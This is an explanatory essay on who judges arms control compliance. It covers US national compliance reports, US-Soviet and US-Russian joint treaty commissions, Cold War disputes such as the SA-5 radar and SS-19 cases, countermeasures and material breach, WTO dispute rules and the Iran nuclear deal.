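# National compliance reports and joint treaty commissions: who judges whether an arms control or AI agreement has been broken

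## Treaty commissions, national reports and the words used to judge compliance

Governments that sign arms control agreements mostly judge for themselves whether the other parties are complying. Delegates from the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have met privately in commissions created by their treaties to raise and answer complaints. Since 1984, the American government has also published its own judgments on whether other states have complied.

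The United States raised one dispute through both a joint commission and a national report. On 23 January 1984 President Ronald Reagan sent Congress a report on Soviet conduct that covered seven matters, including a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia. The administration judged that the radar "almost certainly" violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 (the ABM Treaty), which restricted defences against long-range missiles. According to the fact sheet that accompanied his message to Congress, now at the Reagan Library (1984), American officials had already raised their concerns in diplomatic notes and in the Standing Consultative Commission, the two countries' joint body in Geneva, but the Soviet side had not satisfied them.

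Almost three years later, a member of the House of Lords asked whether Washington had raised the radar in the commission in Geneva, and what Moscow had answered. Baroness Young replied for the British government that the commission's proceedings were confidential. She would say only that the Americans had raised the matter on various occasions and had received no satisfactory reply (Hansard, 1986). The American verdict was public, but even the parliament of a close ally could not see the exchange behind it.

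The commission could not rule against either of its two members, and the report to Congress was one government's opinion about its main adversary, so neither provided a neutral judgment. When two parties disagree about a violation and no court can rule, who decides, and would an agreement on advanced AI be any different?

### The two channels

A *joint commission* is a treaty body in which the parties' own delegates discuss compliance questions and which decides only by agreement. In 2016 and 2017, for example, the United States took a complaint about a new Russian cruise missile to the Special Verification Commission of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (the INF Treaty), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025). The model goes back to the ABM Treaty. Article XIII of that treaty committed the United States and the Soviet Union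 to set up the Standing Consultative Commission promptly, and the commission's first listed task was to consider questions about compliance.

A commission of this kind works only while both parties attend. In January 2023 the State Department complained that Russia had not convened a session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the joint body of the New START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The next month President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty, and the Russian foreign ministry said this ruled out both inspections and consultative meetings.

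In a *national report*, one government publishes its judgement of other states' compliance, and sometimes of its own. It doesn't need any other government's consent to do so. A recent example is the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), which deals mainly with events of 2024. Diplomats write the report, but the facts come largely from the intelligence agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence has to concur in the text. In the first part, the American government assesses itself and concludes that it was in compliance with all its obligations. Readers may give this conclusion less weight because it is a self-assessment. The chapters on other countries give the conclusion first, then the conduct that raised the question, and then whatever the United States has done to resolve it. The department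 puts some conclusions only in secret annexes.

A *finding* is the conclusion a national report reaches on one compliance question. In the 2025 edition, the department found that North Korea was violating two articles of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, when it announced its withdrawal in 2003. A finding does not always allege a violation, and the department found that the evidence did not support concluding that Burma had violated the same treaty in 2024, though the department remained worried about Burma's silence over past nuclear work.

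Current reports also record a "compliance concern" when officials have reason to believe that a state may have broken an obligation but the facts or the law remain uncertain. Officials make no determination in these cases, and they do not issue findings about what a state might do in future. In 1984, Reagan's officials indicated doubt by grading their accusations, calling some Soviet acts violations and others "probable" or "likely" violations.

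A joint commission serves the parties to a particular treaty or family of treaties. The American report is broader, covering nuclear, chemical, biological and conventional weapons, and it includes countries with which the United States has little contact. Burma is one example, since American contact with its government shrank after the 2021 coup. In such cases, the public finding may be most of what the two governments communicate about compliance.

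### Monitoring and verification

People outside the field tend to use "monitoring" and "verification" interchangeably, which hides the step where most disputes begin. *Monitoring* means collecting and analysing information about what another party is doing. An inspector who counts the warheads on a missile is monitoring. *Verification* means using the results, together with the treaty text and diplomatic exchanges, to judge whether the party is keeping the agreement. When a government concludes from the inspector's count that the other side is within its limit, it is verifying.

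The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* makes the same distinction and places verification at the political level. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* defines verification more specifically, as the process by which one country assesses another's compliance. In both accounts, a government still judges compliance, even when better sensors improve the evidence.

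The State Department's judgements of Russia's compliance with New START were firmer on inspections than on warhead numbers. Russia had refused to admit American inspectors, and in January 2023 the department reported that it could not certify Russia as compliant with the treaty. It made no finding of noncompliance on the central question of how many warheads Russia had deployed. It could not determine the number without inspections, but it assessed that Russia had probably been under the limit at the end of 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service, a senior official later said that the intelligence agencies had been able to confirm that Russia was still within the treaty's caps at the end of 2023, but that the department was less confident in its assessments without the treaty's own procedures.

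Much of what a government knows in such cases comes from its *national technical means*, which are its own satellites, radars, seismic sensors and signals collection. American listening posts, for example, picked up the radio signals from Soviet missile tests. Both sides depended on these instruments, so the treaties protected them. Under the ABM Treaty, each party agreed not to interfere with the other's technical means or deliberately conceal things from them. The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II) of 1979 allowed a party to encrypt its test signals, known as telemetry, except where encryption impeded verification. The two sides were unlikely to agree easily on how much data verification required, and Soviet encryption became one of the seven matters in Reagan's report.

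Later treaties added on-site monitoring. The INF Treaty brought short-notice inspections of listed sites and permanent monitoring at the gates of one missile assembly plant in each country. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 combined inspections with data exchanges and notifications, though both sides still gathered most of the information they needed with their own satellites and remote sensors. New START allowed each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. The Congressional Research Service's caution that a determined cheat could probably hide some kinds of violation applies to all these arrangements.

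Few countries own such equipment, and the others have to rely on a third-party body, an international organisation whose own staff gather facts about compliance. States that rely on such a body for monitoring may still judge compliance themselves. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions, has not entered into force, but the organisation preparing for it already runs about 90 per cent of a planned 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. It passes their data to its member states and helps them locate events, but the members decide what each event was.

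### Compliance and adherence

In current American reports, *compliance* concerns legally binding duties and *adherence* concerns political commitments, which are promises that do not bind a state in law. The Reagan administration drew a similar distinction when it judged Soviet encryption under SALT II, which the two countries signed in June 1979 but never ratified. Under international law, a state that has signed a treaty must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it has decided not to ratify. After the United States made clear in 1981 that it would not ratify SALT II, the two governments only told each other that they would respect its terms. The administration therefore found that the encryption had breached a legal obligation before 1981 and a political commitment afterwards.

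It called both of these violations. It also used the word for a large Soviet military exercise in September 1981, for which Moscow had given inadequate notice under the Helsinki Final Act. That 1975 political document asked for advance warning of manoeuvres by more than 25,000 ground troops. The U.S. Department of State now keeps "violation" for binding agreements and would call a case like this non-adherence. Comparisons of the number of violations in 1980s reports and recent ones have to allow for this change.

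The distinction between a treaty violation and a broken political promise matters because a violation can entitle the injured party to legal remedies. From 2023 the United States responded to Russia's conduct under New START by withholding data and notifications and revoking Russian inspectors' visas. It defended these steps as lawful countermeasures that it would reverse if Russia returned to compliance. If a state breaks a political promise, the other side has no treaty rights to invoke, but it can protest or stop keeping its own promises.

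### The treaties and their commissions

Seven agreements between Washington and Moscow supply most of the history. Their limits apply to each side separately.

| Agreement | Signed; in force | Subject | Joint commission | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | May 1972; October 1972 | Freeze on launchers for intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles | Standing Consultative Commission | Five-year term ended in 1977; both sides agreed to observe it until they completed SALT II |
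| ABM Treaty | May 1972; October 1972 | Missile defences at two sites, cut to one in 1974; no defence of the whole territory | Standing Consultative Commission | Ended June 2002, on US withdrawal |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | July 1974; December 1990 | No underground nuclear weapon test above 150 kilotons | None in the 1974 text; a 1990 protocol added a Bilateral Consultative Commission | In force |
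| SALT II | June 1979; never | 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 | Standing Consultative Commission | Never ratified |
| INF Treaty | December 1987; June 1988 | Ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Special Verification Commission | Lapsed August 2019, on US withdrawal |
| START | July 1991; December 1994 | 6,000 warheads, by the treaty's counting rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission | Expired December 2009 |
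| New START | April 2010; February 2011 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Bilateral Consultative Commission (separate from the test-ban body) | Expired 5 February 2026 |

Only the Threshold Test Ban Treaty is still in force, and it does not limit how many weapons either country may have. New START, the last treaty that did, has expired. In September 2025 Putin proposed that both sides informally keep to its central limits for a year. The United States never formally replied, and on the day the treaty expired President Donald Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized" one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). Six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told his parliament that Russia would keep to the old limits only as long as the United States did the same. Neither country now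 faces any legally binding limit on deploying strategic weapons, as Liang notes in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026).

Nothing has replaced the treaty. Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) describes the outcome as modest and explains that China has little reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. Daryl Kimball notes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the United States still has no arms control negotiations under way with Russia or China.

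Lavrov's pledge is a conditional political commitment. If Russia deployed a 1,551st warhead, an American report could treat that only as a question of adherence. The commission that used to handle such questions no longer has a treaty to work under.

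## How joint commissions handle a compliance question

The Standing Consultative Commission met in secret, but in September 1979 its American commissioner, Robert Buchheim, and his predecessor, Sidney Graybeal, described its work to senators who were deciding whether to approve SALT II. The senators heard them in a closed session and released a censored transcript six weeks later as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Archives have since opened some of the White House papers on the same disputes, so readers can compare what officials told the Senate with what they had told the president.

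### The commission's rules

According to a paper at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, American negotiators proposed a forum for compliance questions in 1969, in the second week of the first strategic arms talks. The proposal led to Article XIII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), the ABM Treaty, which gave a joint commission seven tasks. None of them was to decide whether a party had broken the treaty. Delegates would consider compliance questions and "ambiguous" situations, exchange information voluntarily, discuss unintended interference with each other's technical means, and agree on procedures for destroying surplus weapons. They could also consider changes in the strategic situation, amendments to the treaty and further limits on arms.

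A memorandum of 21 December 1972 set up the commission. Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it wanted. Graybeal had spent fourteen years at the CIA working on foreign missiles and space activities, and the first Soviet commissioner, G. I. Ustinov, was a general. The two sides had to meet at least twice a year, normally in Geneva, and either commissioner could call an extra session. Regulations of May 1973 added that the commissioners would take turns presiding, tell each other the topics in advance when possible, and exchange messages between sessions.

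These rules did not provide for a vote, an outside chairman or a deadline for answering a question. If the commissioners disagreed, the question remained unresolved. But they could make new rules together. In 1974 the commission worked out detailed procedures for dismantling old missile launchers, which the American secretary of state and the Soviet foreign minister signed. Graybeal told the senators that these procedures were as binding as any other international agreement. Such work took up the great majority of the commission's time, and Buchheim said that compliance questions took only a small fraction.

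The eighth regulation kept the proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Baroness Young relied on this rule in the House of Lords. But Graybeal said the Americans had made clear while negotiating it that no commissioner could veto a decision by the United States government to publish. Six congressional committees received a record of any understanding the commission reached, but not the minutes of the meetings where officials decided which questions to raise there.

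### From an intelligence report to a question in Geneva

The dispute over the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile system, went through every stage of the process. The ABM Treaty banned both sides from testing air defence equipment "in an ABM mode", meaning against long-range ballistic missiles, because a country with many anti-aircraft sites might upgrade them into a nationwide missile defence. During 1973 and 1974, American intelligence detected signs that an SA-5 radar was tracking ballistic missiles as they fell towards a Soviet test range.

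Officials then had to compare this with the treaty, which did not define the phrase. The United States had issued its own definition in a unilateral statement in April 1972, and had exempted radars used at test ranges for safety or to measure tests. The Soviet radar might have been used for one of these purposes.

An intelligence group and a policy group, both within the National Security Council system, studied such cases and sent recommendations to the president, who decided, rather than the commissioner, whether to raise them. When Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether there were guidelines, Buchheim gave only what he called common sense. A question had to relate to the terms of an existing agreement, and it should not endanger intelligence sources, annoy everyone over something trivial or take more collection effort than the subject was worth. Beyond that, he said, the process was ad hoc.

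Preparing for a session could also divide the American government. CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985) contains the options officials prepared for a later session, where the Americans had to answer a Soviet proposal on dismantling submarine missile launchers. The State Department wanted to bargain over the proposal, the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to refuse it, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to wait. A covering memo described the executive branch as "once again highly fractured". The delegation in Geneva could not take a position until the president had settled the argument. This work needs experienced people, and Arms Control Today's *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (2026) argues that the trained staff, routines and professional relationships behind it have since been lost.

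The Americans raised the SA-5 at the end of a special session early in 1975. On 5 March President Gerald Ford reviewed the matter with his advisers. According to minutes of the National Security Council (1975), the CIA's director, William Colby, called it the closest thing the United States had found to a technical violation, but pointed out that it would be allowed under the American statement if the radar was only measuring tests. The defense secretary, James Schlesinger, called it "a true ambiguity".

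Three weeks later the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 290* (1975) instructed Graybeal to ask for clarification. If the Soviet side objected that it could not tell which tests he meant, he was to answer that he had already told them enough. If they persisted, he could name the SA-5 and mention that its radar could operate near 6,700 megahertz, but only after checking with Washington again. Each extra detail would have revealed a little more about what American sensors could pick up.

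The Soviet delegates replied that they had tested no air defence radar in an ABM mode and that the treaty did not limit the use of other radars for range safety or measurement. They had noticed the exemption in the American unilateral statement, and Graybeal told the senators that the statement "may have hurt us". Soon afterwards, American intelligence observed that the activity had stopped, although neither side had conceded the legal point.

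The commission then spent several years on the wording. On 1 November 1978 the two commissioners initialled an agreed statement that defined testing in an ABM mode. A radar met the definition if, for example, it tracked a ballistic missile and guided an interceptor towards it. More usefully for the Americans, both sides promised not to use air defence radars at test ranges to take measurements of strategic ballistic missiles, which closed the gap left by the 1972 exemption. The text stayed secret until the United States and Russia agreed to release it after the Soviet Union broke up.

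### Explanation, changed practice and deadlock

Other compliance questions ended earlier in this sequence. The SALT I Interim Agreement prohibited new launchers, and in 1973 the United States saw new silos of an unfamiliar design being built at Soviet missile bases. The Soviet side said these were underground control centres and that American satellites could confirm it. But the silos had quick-opening doors, and the old control centres were still standing. In *Meeting of the National Security Council* (1975), his briefing paper for Ford, Kissinger wrote that the evidence pointed to control centres but could not exclude missiles. The American delegation had told the Soviet side that destroying the old centres and redesigning the doors would settle the matter, but it did not get a commitment to do so. After more discussion and more intelligence, the United States accepted the Soviet explanation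 and closed the question in early 1977.

The strongest Soviet complaint was that American shelters hid missile silos from satellites. From 1973, crews strengthening Minuteman silos covered them with prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet, roughly four times the size of the largest earlier ones. The Interim Agreement banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification, but the Americans replied that the shelters kept out the weather. In 1975 Graybeal was instructed to deny any concealment but offer to change the shelters as part of a settlement that also dealt with American complaints. (In 1979 he advised the senators against linking one compliance issue to another.) The United States cut the shelters' size by almost half in 1977. The Soviet side was still dissatisfied, and the Americans stopped using the shelters in May 1979, during the SALT II negotiations.

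The commission did not resolve the dispute over the SS-19, a new Soviet missile. The Interim Agreement barred each side from converting launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones, but the negotiators had failed to agree on what "heavy" meant. The United States had therefore declared unilaterally that it would treat any missile significantly larger than the biggest existing light one as heavy. The Soviet Union immediately rejected this. The SS-19 had a volume of about 100 cubic metres, compared with 69 for the missile it replaced, according to *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical study by the conservative Heritage Foundation. Graybeal's delegation raised the missile in early 1975, mainly to show that the United States cared about the distinction. Kissinger had told Ford that there was little legal basis for alleging a violation.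 At the meeting on 5 March, Schlesinger said of unilateral statements, "They make you feel good, but not much else." The two governments moved the subject to the SALT II negotiations, where they agreed on a dividing line based on weight, and the SS-19 stayed in service.

Graybeal knew of one clear Soviet violation, which was of the commission's own procedures. As the Soviet navy launched new missile submarines, the Soviet Union had to dismantle older land-based launchers within four months. In early 1976 it missed the deadline for 41 of them. Its delegates admitted this before the Americans could raise it, promised to finish by 1 June, and agreed to send no more of the new submarines on sea trials until then. The State Department reported that they kept both promises. But the newspaper columnist Jack Anderson, relying on leaked intelligence, wrote that the work had continued until October.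 Officials told the senators that the Soviet Union had never had more working launchers than it was allowed, but government censors cut much of their reply to Anderson from the published transcript.

### The record to 1979

The State Department listed all these disputes in a July 1979 paper, *Compliance With SALT I Agreements*, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with the hearing. The United States had raised eight questions and the Soviet Union six. Graybeal's list has only five Soviet questions because the sixth came after he left the post.

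| Raised by | Question | Result by 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | New silos of unfamiliar design | Americans accepted the Soviet explanation in 1977 |
| United States | Growing concealment of weapons programmes | Growth stopped by early 1975 |
| United States | Size of the SS-19 missile | No agreement in the commission; moved to SALT II |
| United States | SA-5 radar tracking ballistic missiles | Activity stopped; agreed definition in 1978 |
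| United States | Inaccurate report on dismantling ABM test launchers | Americans asked for accurate reports in future |
| United States | New ABM radar on the Kamchatka peninsula | Both sides agreed that Kamchatka was an existing test range |
| United States | Late dismantling of old missile launchers | Soviet side admitted the delay and caught up |
| United States | Net over a silo at a test range | Soviet side denied that the agreement applied, then removed the net |
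| Soviet Union | Shelters over Minuteman silos | Americans shrank them, then gave them up |
| Soviet Union | 177 disused Atlas and Titan I launchers | Americans supplied information; SALT II exempted them |
| Soviet Union | Radar on Shemya Island, Alaska | Americans explained its purpose |
| Soviet Union | Press leaks about the commission | Americans defended informing the public |
| Soviet Union | Dismantling of an ABM site in Montana | Americans showed photographs; apparently settled |
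| Soviet Union | New American early-warning radars | Americans supplied technical data; Soviet side "took note" |

The two lists were close in length partly by design. Buchheim said that the Soviet side insisted on roughly equal numbers of topics, and Graybeal thought it had raised the disused launchers partly to even the count. The number of questions is therefore weak evidence of which country behaved better. Some issues that looked settled in 1979 also came up again. The CIA's 1985 document again lists the early-warning radars among Soviet concerns and the possible upgrading of anti-aircraft missiles among American ones.

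The State Department's paper was itself a national report, five years before Reagan's. It updated a paper that the Carter administration had sent to the Senate in February 1978, and the Soviet side had complained about that earlier paper in the commission the following month. The State Department's paper also covered six kinds of accusation from the press that the United States had not raised in Geneva as violations. One was that Soviet lasers had blinded American satellites in 1975. Government analysts had concluded that the satellites saw fires from broken gas pipelines. The Heritage Foundation cited a trade magazine's report that the radiation was at least ten times as intense as that from a missile launch, too strong for a fire. Readers without access to the satellite data could not tell which account was right.

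Unlike Reagan's report, the Carter papers were meant to show that the commission worked and that the Senate could safely approve another treaty, so they call for some caution. Buchheim went further than the record allowed when he wrote that in every case either the Soviet practice had stopped or new information had removed the concern. Neither was true of the SS-19. Still, the secret papers support the main conclusion. In 1975 Kissinger told Ford privately that there was no evidence of any violation of the basic provisions, as administration officials were also saying in public. Kissinger had a political interest too, since he feared that Senator Henry Jackson would use compliance disputes to defeat the next agreement, but he had no obvious reason to mislead the president about the evidence.

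### Quiet consultation and its critics

In private, a government can change what it is doing without admitting that it was wrong. The Soviet side removed the net over its silo while maintaining that the agreement did not apply to it, and the United States gave up its Minuteman shelters while denying that they had ever concealed anything. A public accusation would have made both retreats harder. The admission about the 41 launchers is stronger evidence, because Howard Stoertz, a senior CIA analyst, judged that it must have been difficult and must have needed approval from the top of the Soviet leadership. According to Buchheim, Soviet delegates would tolerate almost any language in a closed room, including the word "cheating", but not "out in the street". Graybeal added that delegates could clear up an ambiguous situation before outsiders concluded that the treaty was collapsing.

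The critics thought the Soviet Union was using this patience to gain time. The Heritage Foundation wrote that the Soviets had carried out more than a dozen of the disputed SA-5 radar tests before the United States complained, enough to collect the data they wanted. On this view, the tests stopped because they were finished, and the commission deserved no credit. The Foundation made a similar point about the net. It also argued that a government that hides an activity should have to prove it is legal, and that small infractions mattered for what they revealed about Soviet intentions, even when they had no military value.

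Some senators worried more about their own government. John Glenn expected that an administration which had campaigned hard for SALT II would be reluctant to report violations of it. Graybeal disagreed, arguing that an unresolved question would undermine the agreement the administration wanted to protect. Muskie pointed out that the public heard specific accusations but only general reassurances in reply, so it would naturally believe the accusations.

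The critics were right about the delays. Kissinger said the routine SA-5 tests began in April 1974, so at least nine months passed before anyone raised them in Geneva. The first SS-19 test took place in April 1973 and the complaint came in early 1975, partly because analysts needed time to estimate the missile's size and partly because officials disagreed about how to approach the subject. The American evidence doesn't show whether the Soviet Union stopped the radar tests because of the complaint. But the State Department judged that turning the SA-5 into a missile defence would have taken much more testing, which would have looked visibly different, and the 1978 statement then ruled out the practice that had caused the dispute. In that case quiet consultation produced a better rule, and the delay did little harm. Consultation could do nothing about the SS-19, but a public accusation could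 not have supplied the definition that the negotiators had failed to obtain either. The Heritage study itself quoted a defence analyst's view that the missile violated only a unilateral American understanding.

### The later commissions

Later treaties gave their commissions more information. The Standing Consultative Commission had depended on national technical means and whatever each side chose to disclose. Under the INF Treaty, delegates to the Special Verification Commission could also cite inspectors' reports and data that both sides were required to exchange. That commission had no fixed schedule and met whenever either party asked. Its mandate was to "resolve" compliance questions, not just "consider" them as under the ABM Treaty, but it still needed both parties' agreement to do so.

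START's negotiators added deadlines. Under the 1991 protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, a party with an urgent concern could demand a special session. The other party had seven days to reply and could postpone the proposed date by no more than ten days. The session could last no longer than 30 days. The complaining party could also propose a "visit with special right of access" to the site of concern, but the other party could offer a different way to resolve the concern, so the visit depended on its consent. Discussions remained confidential, but recorded agreements were public unless the parties decided otherwise. This reversed the earlier rule, which had kept the 1978 radar statement secret.

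New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission returned to a regular schedule of at least two sessions a year, unless the parties agreed otherwise. Besides compliance, it dealt with whether the treaty covered new kinds of weapon and how many missile tests the parties would exchange telemetry on each year. Its delegates had far more information than Graybeal did, including notifications and inspection results, but like him they could not compel an answer.

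## Who has the legal right to decide that a treaty has been broken

When the delegates in a joint commission cannot agree, each government still has its own view of whether the other has broken the treaty. Forming that view, publishing it and acting on it are three separate acts, although people arguing about national findings often treat them as one.

A government can assess a possible violation privately without publishing a finding, or publish a finding and keep observing the treaty. In 1975 President Ford's advisers debated privately how close the Soviet SA-5 radar tests came to a violation, and the administration published no finding. In 1984 President Reagan published his judgement on the Krasnoyarsk radar but continued to observe the ABM Treaty. A government can also leave a treaty without alleging any violation. The ABM Treaty let either party withdraw on six months' notice if it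 decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and the United States did not accuse Russia of cheating when it withdrew in 2002.

International law puts few limits on a state's freedom to judge that another has broken a treaty, or to publish that judgement. The United States read even the Standing Consultative Commission's privacy rule as allowing it to publish its own conclusions. Acting on a judgement is harder to justify, because the response may itself break the treaty unless the law excuses it.

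### Judging without a court

International courts and arbitrators can rule only on states that have agreed to let them. The best-known statement of what happens before such a ruling came from a 1978 dispute over air travel. Pan American World Airways wanted to fly passengers from the American West Coast to Paris, with a change to a smaller aircraft in London. French officials held that the two countries' 1946 air services agreement did not allow the change. Pan Am flew anyway, French police intervened, and American regulators moved to restrict French airlines' flights in return.

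The two governments then agreed to arbitration. In *Case Concerning Air Service Agreement*, published by the United Nations, the arbitrators held by two votes to one that Pan Am could change aircraft as long as the journey remained one continuous service. They held unanimously that the United States had the right to retaliate before any tribunal had ruled. They wrote that, unless a treaty provides otherwise, "each State establishes for itself its legal situation vis-à-vis other States".

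A state that concludes it is the victim of a violation may therefore take *countermeasures*, steps that would normally be unlawful but that the other side's violation excuses. The arbitrators required some equivalence between the countermeasure and the alleged breach. They thought a state could take countermeasures even when it had a duty to negotiate, but they warned of escalation and called such steps "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party". The right to start countermeasures largely disappears once a tribunal can act and order temporary protection.

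The International Law Commission (2001), the United Nations body of lawyers that works to codify international law, later limited what governments could infer from this award. It said that a state that takes countermeasures based on its own assessment does so at its own risk, and may itself be responsible for a wrongful act if that assessment is wrong. In the commission's reading, the Americans won because France had in fact broken the agreement. The arbitrators did not rule that an honest but mistaken belief would have been enough.

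The commission also set conditions for countermeasures. The injured state must first demand that the other side comply, and must offer to negotiate. Its countermeasures must be proportionate and must not involve force. They should also be reversible as far as possible, since their purpose is to bring the other state back into compliance, not to punish it. The United States followed this pattern in 2023 with its reversible countermeasures under New START.

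None of this applies to *retorsion*, the legal term for acts that are unfriendly but lawful, such as cutting voluntary aid or limiting diplomatic contacts. A government with weak evidence can respond this way without legal risk, because retorsion doesn't need a violation to justify it.

### Material breach

Countermeasures leave the treaty in force. A party that wants to suspend or end the treaty because of a violation has to show a *material breach* under Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980). The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, though American officials accept much of it as customary law.

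Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties recognises two kinds of material breach: a repudiation of the treaty that the convention does not permit, and the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. The second kind is defined by the importance of the provision, not the size of the violation, though some lawyers add that the violation must also be significant. On either reading, many real violations are not material breaches. For example, the United States could hardly have ended the SALT I agreement just because the Soviet Union dismantled some old launchers a few months late in 1976.

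If one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may invoke it as a ground for suspending the treaty, in whole or in part, or for ending it. The breach does not end the treaty automatically, and the injured party may decide that keeping it is better than having no treaty. The United States declared Russia in material breach of the INF Treaty before withdrawing from it in 2019.

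Article 60 gives the parties to a multilateral treaty three possible responses:

- All the other parties, acting unanimously, can suspend or end the treaty, either between themselves and the defaulting state or for everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the defaulting state.
- Any other party can suspend the treaty for itself, if a material breach by one party radically changes the position of all of them.

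Lawyers often cite disarmament treaties as an example of the third case. If one party builds a banned weapon, every other party loses the protection it gave up its own weapons to get.

The convention also requires a party to notify the others in writing of what it proposes to do and why, and normally to wait at least three months for objections. If another party objects, they must look for a peaceful solution. After twelve months without one, either side can ask the Secretary-General of the United Nations to start conciliation, but the conciliators' report does not bind anyone. Only disputes over the few fundamental rules that no treaty can override may go to the International Court of Justice without both sides' agreement, so the convention does not provide a judge for an ordinary accusation of material breach.

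None of the American-Soviet and American-Russian arms treaties gave any body the authority to rule on whether a party had broken the treaty. Each party kept the right to reach its own conclusion after raising a complaint in the treaty's joint commission, and an unresolved complaint had no automatic consequence. This protected both countries from a hostile ruling, but it also meant that neither could obtain a ruling against the other.

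### Trade rules: no determination without the WTO

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) gave up much of this freedom. The WTO's dispute settlement understanding, in force since 1995, sets out how members resolve complaints about each other's trade measures. Under Article 23, a member that seeks redress for a violation must use the WTO's procedures. It may determine that a violation has occurred only through those procedures, and its determination must be consistent with the WTO's findings. It also needs the WTO's authorisation before it retaliates.

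World Trade Organization members adopt a dispute panel's report unless they all agree to reject it or one of the disputing parties appeals. A losing government therefore cannot block a ruling simply by disagreeing, as either side could in a joint commission.

The European Communities soon afterwards challenged an American law under Article 23. Section 301 and related sections of the Trade Act of 1974 let the US Trade Representative investigate foreign trade practices and retaliate against them. Section 304 required the Trade Representative to determine within 18 months whether another country was denying American rights. The Europeans argued that WTO proceedings could take longer than that, so the law would force the United States to reach its own verdict first. The Americans replied that the law only required the Trade Representative to determine whether a violation had occurred, and that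 the Trade Representative could always find that none had.

The WTO panel's report, *United States* (1999), accepted part of each argument. The panel found that 17 of the 26 cases that had led to WTO recommendations had taken more than 18 months, including 11 brought by the United States. The 18-month deadline could therefore arrive before the WTO had finished. American law did not require the Trade Representative to find a violation at that point, but the statute's wording allowed it, and Article 23 had taken that power away from members.

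The United States nevertheless won. Besides the statute, the panel considered a formal statement the administration had given Congress and assurances American lawyers had given the panel. The government had committed in both to base any finding of violation on the WTO's own rulings. The panel held that these commitments removed the conflict, but that its conclusion would no longer hold if the United States abandoned them. The Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the World Trade Organization (WTO)* says only that the panel found the United States was complying with its obligations, which makes the victory sound less conditional than it was.

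Later practice strained the rule further. The Cato Institute (2022), a libertarian research group in Washington, argued that the first Trump administration had stretched Section 301 beyond its purpose and acted against American WTO obligations. A WTO panel ruled against the administration's tariffs on China in 2020, but the United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had stopped functioning in 2019 because Washington had blocked new appointments. The appeal left the ruling without effect. Panels' power is also limited by design. In a passage that the International Trade Administration reproduces, the American government told Congress that panels could recommend that a country keep its commitments but could not order it to change its laws.

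Governments still publish judgements of each other's compliance despite Article 23. USTR published its latest assessment of China, the *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026), in March 2026, and its list of that year's publications (USTR, 2026) includes a similar report on Russia. China's commerce ministry published its third report on American compliance in October 2025, in which it complained of trade bullying and double standards in industrial policy, according to Xinhua's *China issues 2025 report on US WTO compliance* (2025).

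These reports can coexist with Article 23 because the ban applies when a member seeks redress. A report that informs a legislature or embarrasses a rival is not by itself a claim for redress. The legal position would change if the Trade Representative used the report's conclusions to raise tariffs without a WTO ruling. WTO rules therefore restrict acting on a judgement much more than publishing it.

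### The Iran deal: when one party's belief brings back sanctions

In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The other participants were Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored Iran's conduct, and a Joint Commission of the participants discussed complaints.

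The United States also judged the deal under its own law, the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015. Every 90 days, the president was to certify that Iran was fully carrying out the agreement and had not committed an uncured material breach, and that suspending sanctions remained proportionate to Iran's actions and vital to American security. President Trump's administration certified this twice in 2017, but he refused to do so on 13 October. The same day, the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, stated that Iran was implementing its nuclear commitments.

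Trump accused Iran of several violations, including exceeding its limit on heavy water, which some reactors use. Iran had slightly exceeded that limit twice in 2016 and had then sent the excess abroad. But Trump refused to certify the deal on the ground that the sanctions relief was out of proportion to Iran's concessions. The inspectors had checked whether Iran was keeping to the limits, while the president had judged the broader question of whether the bargain was worth keeping. People who heard only that he would not certify the deal could easily think he had found that Iran had cheated.

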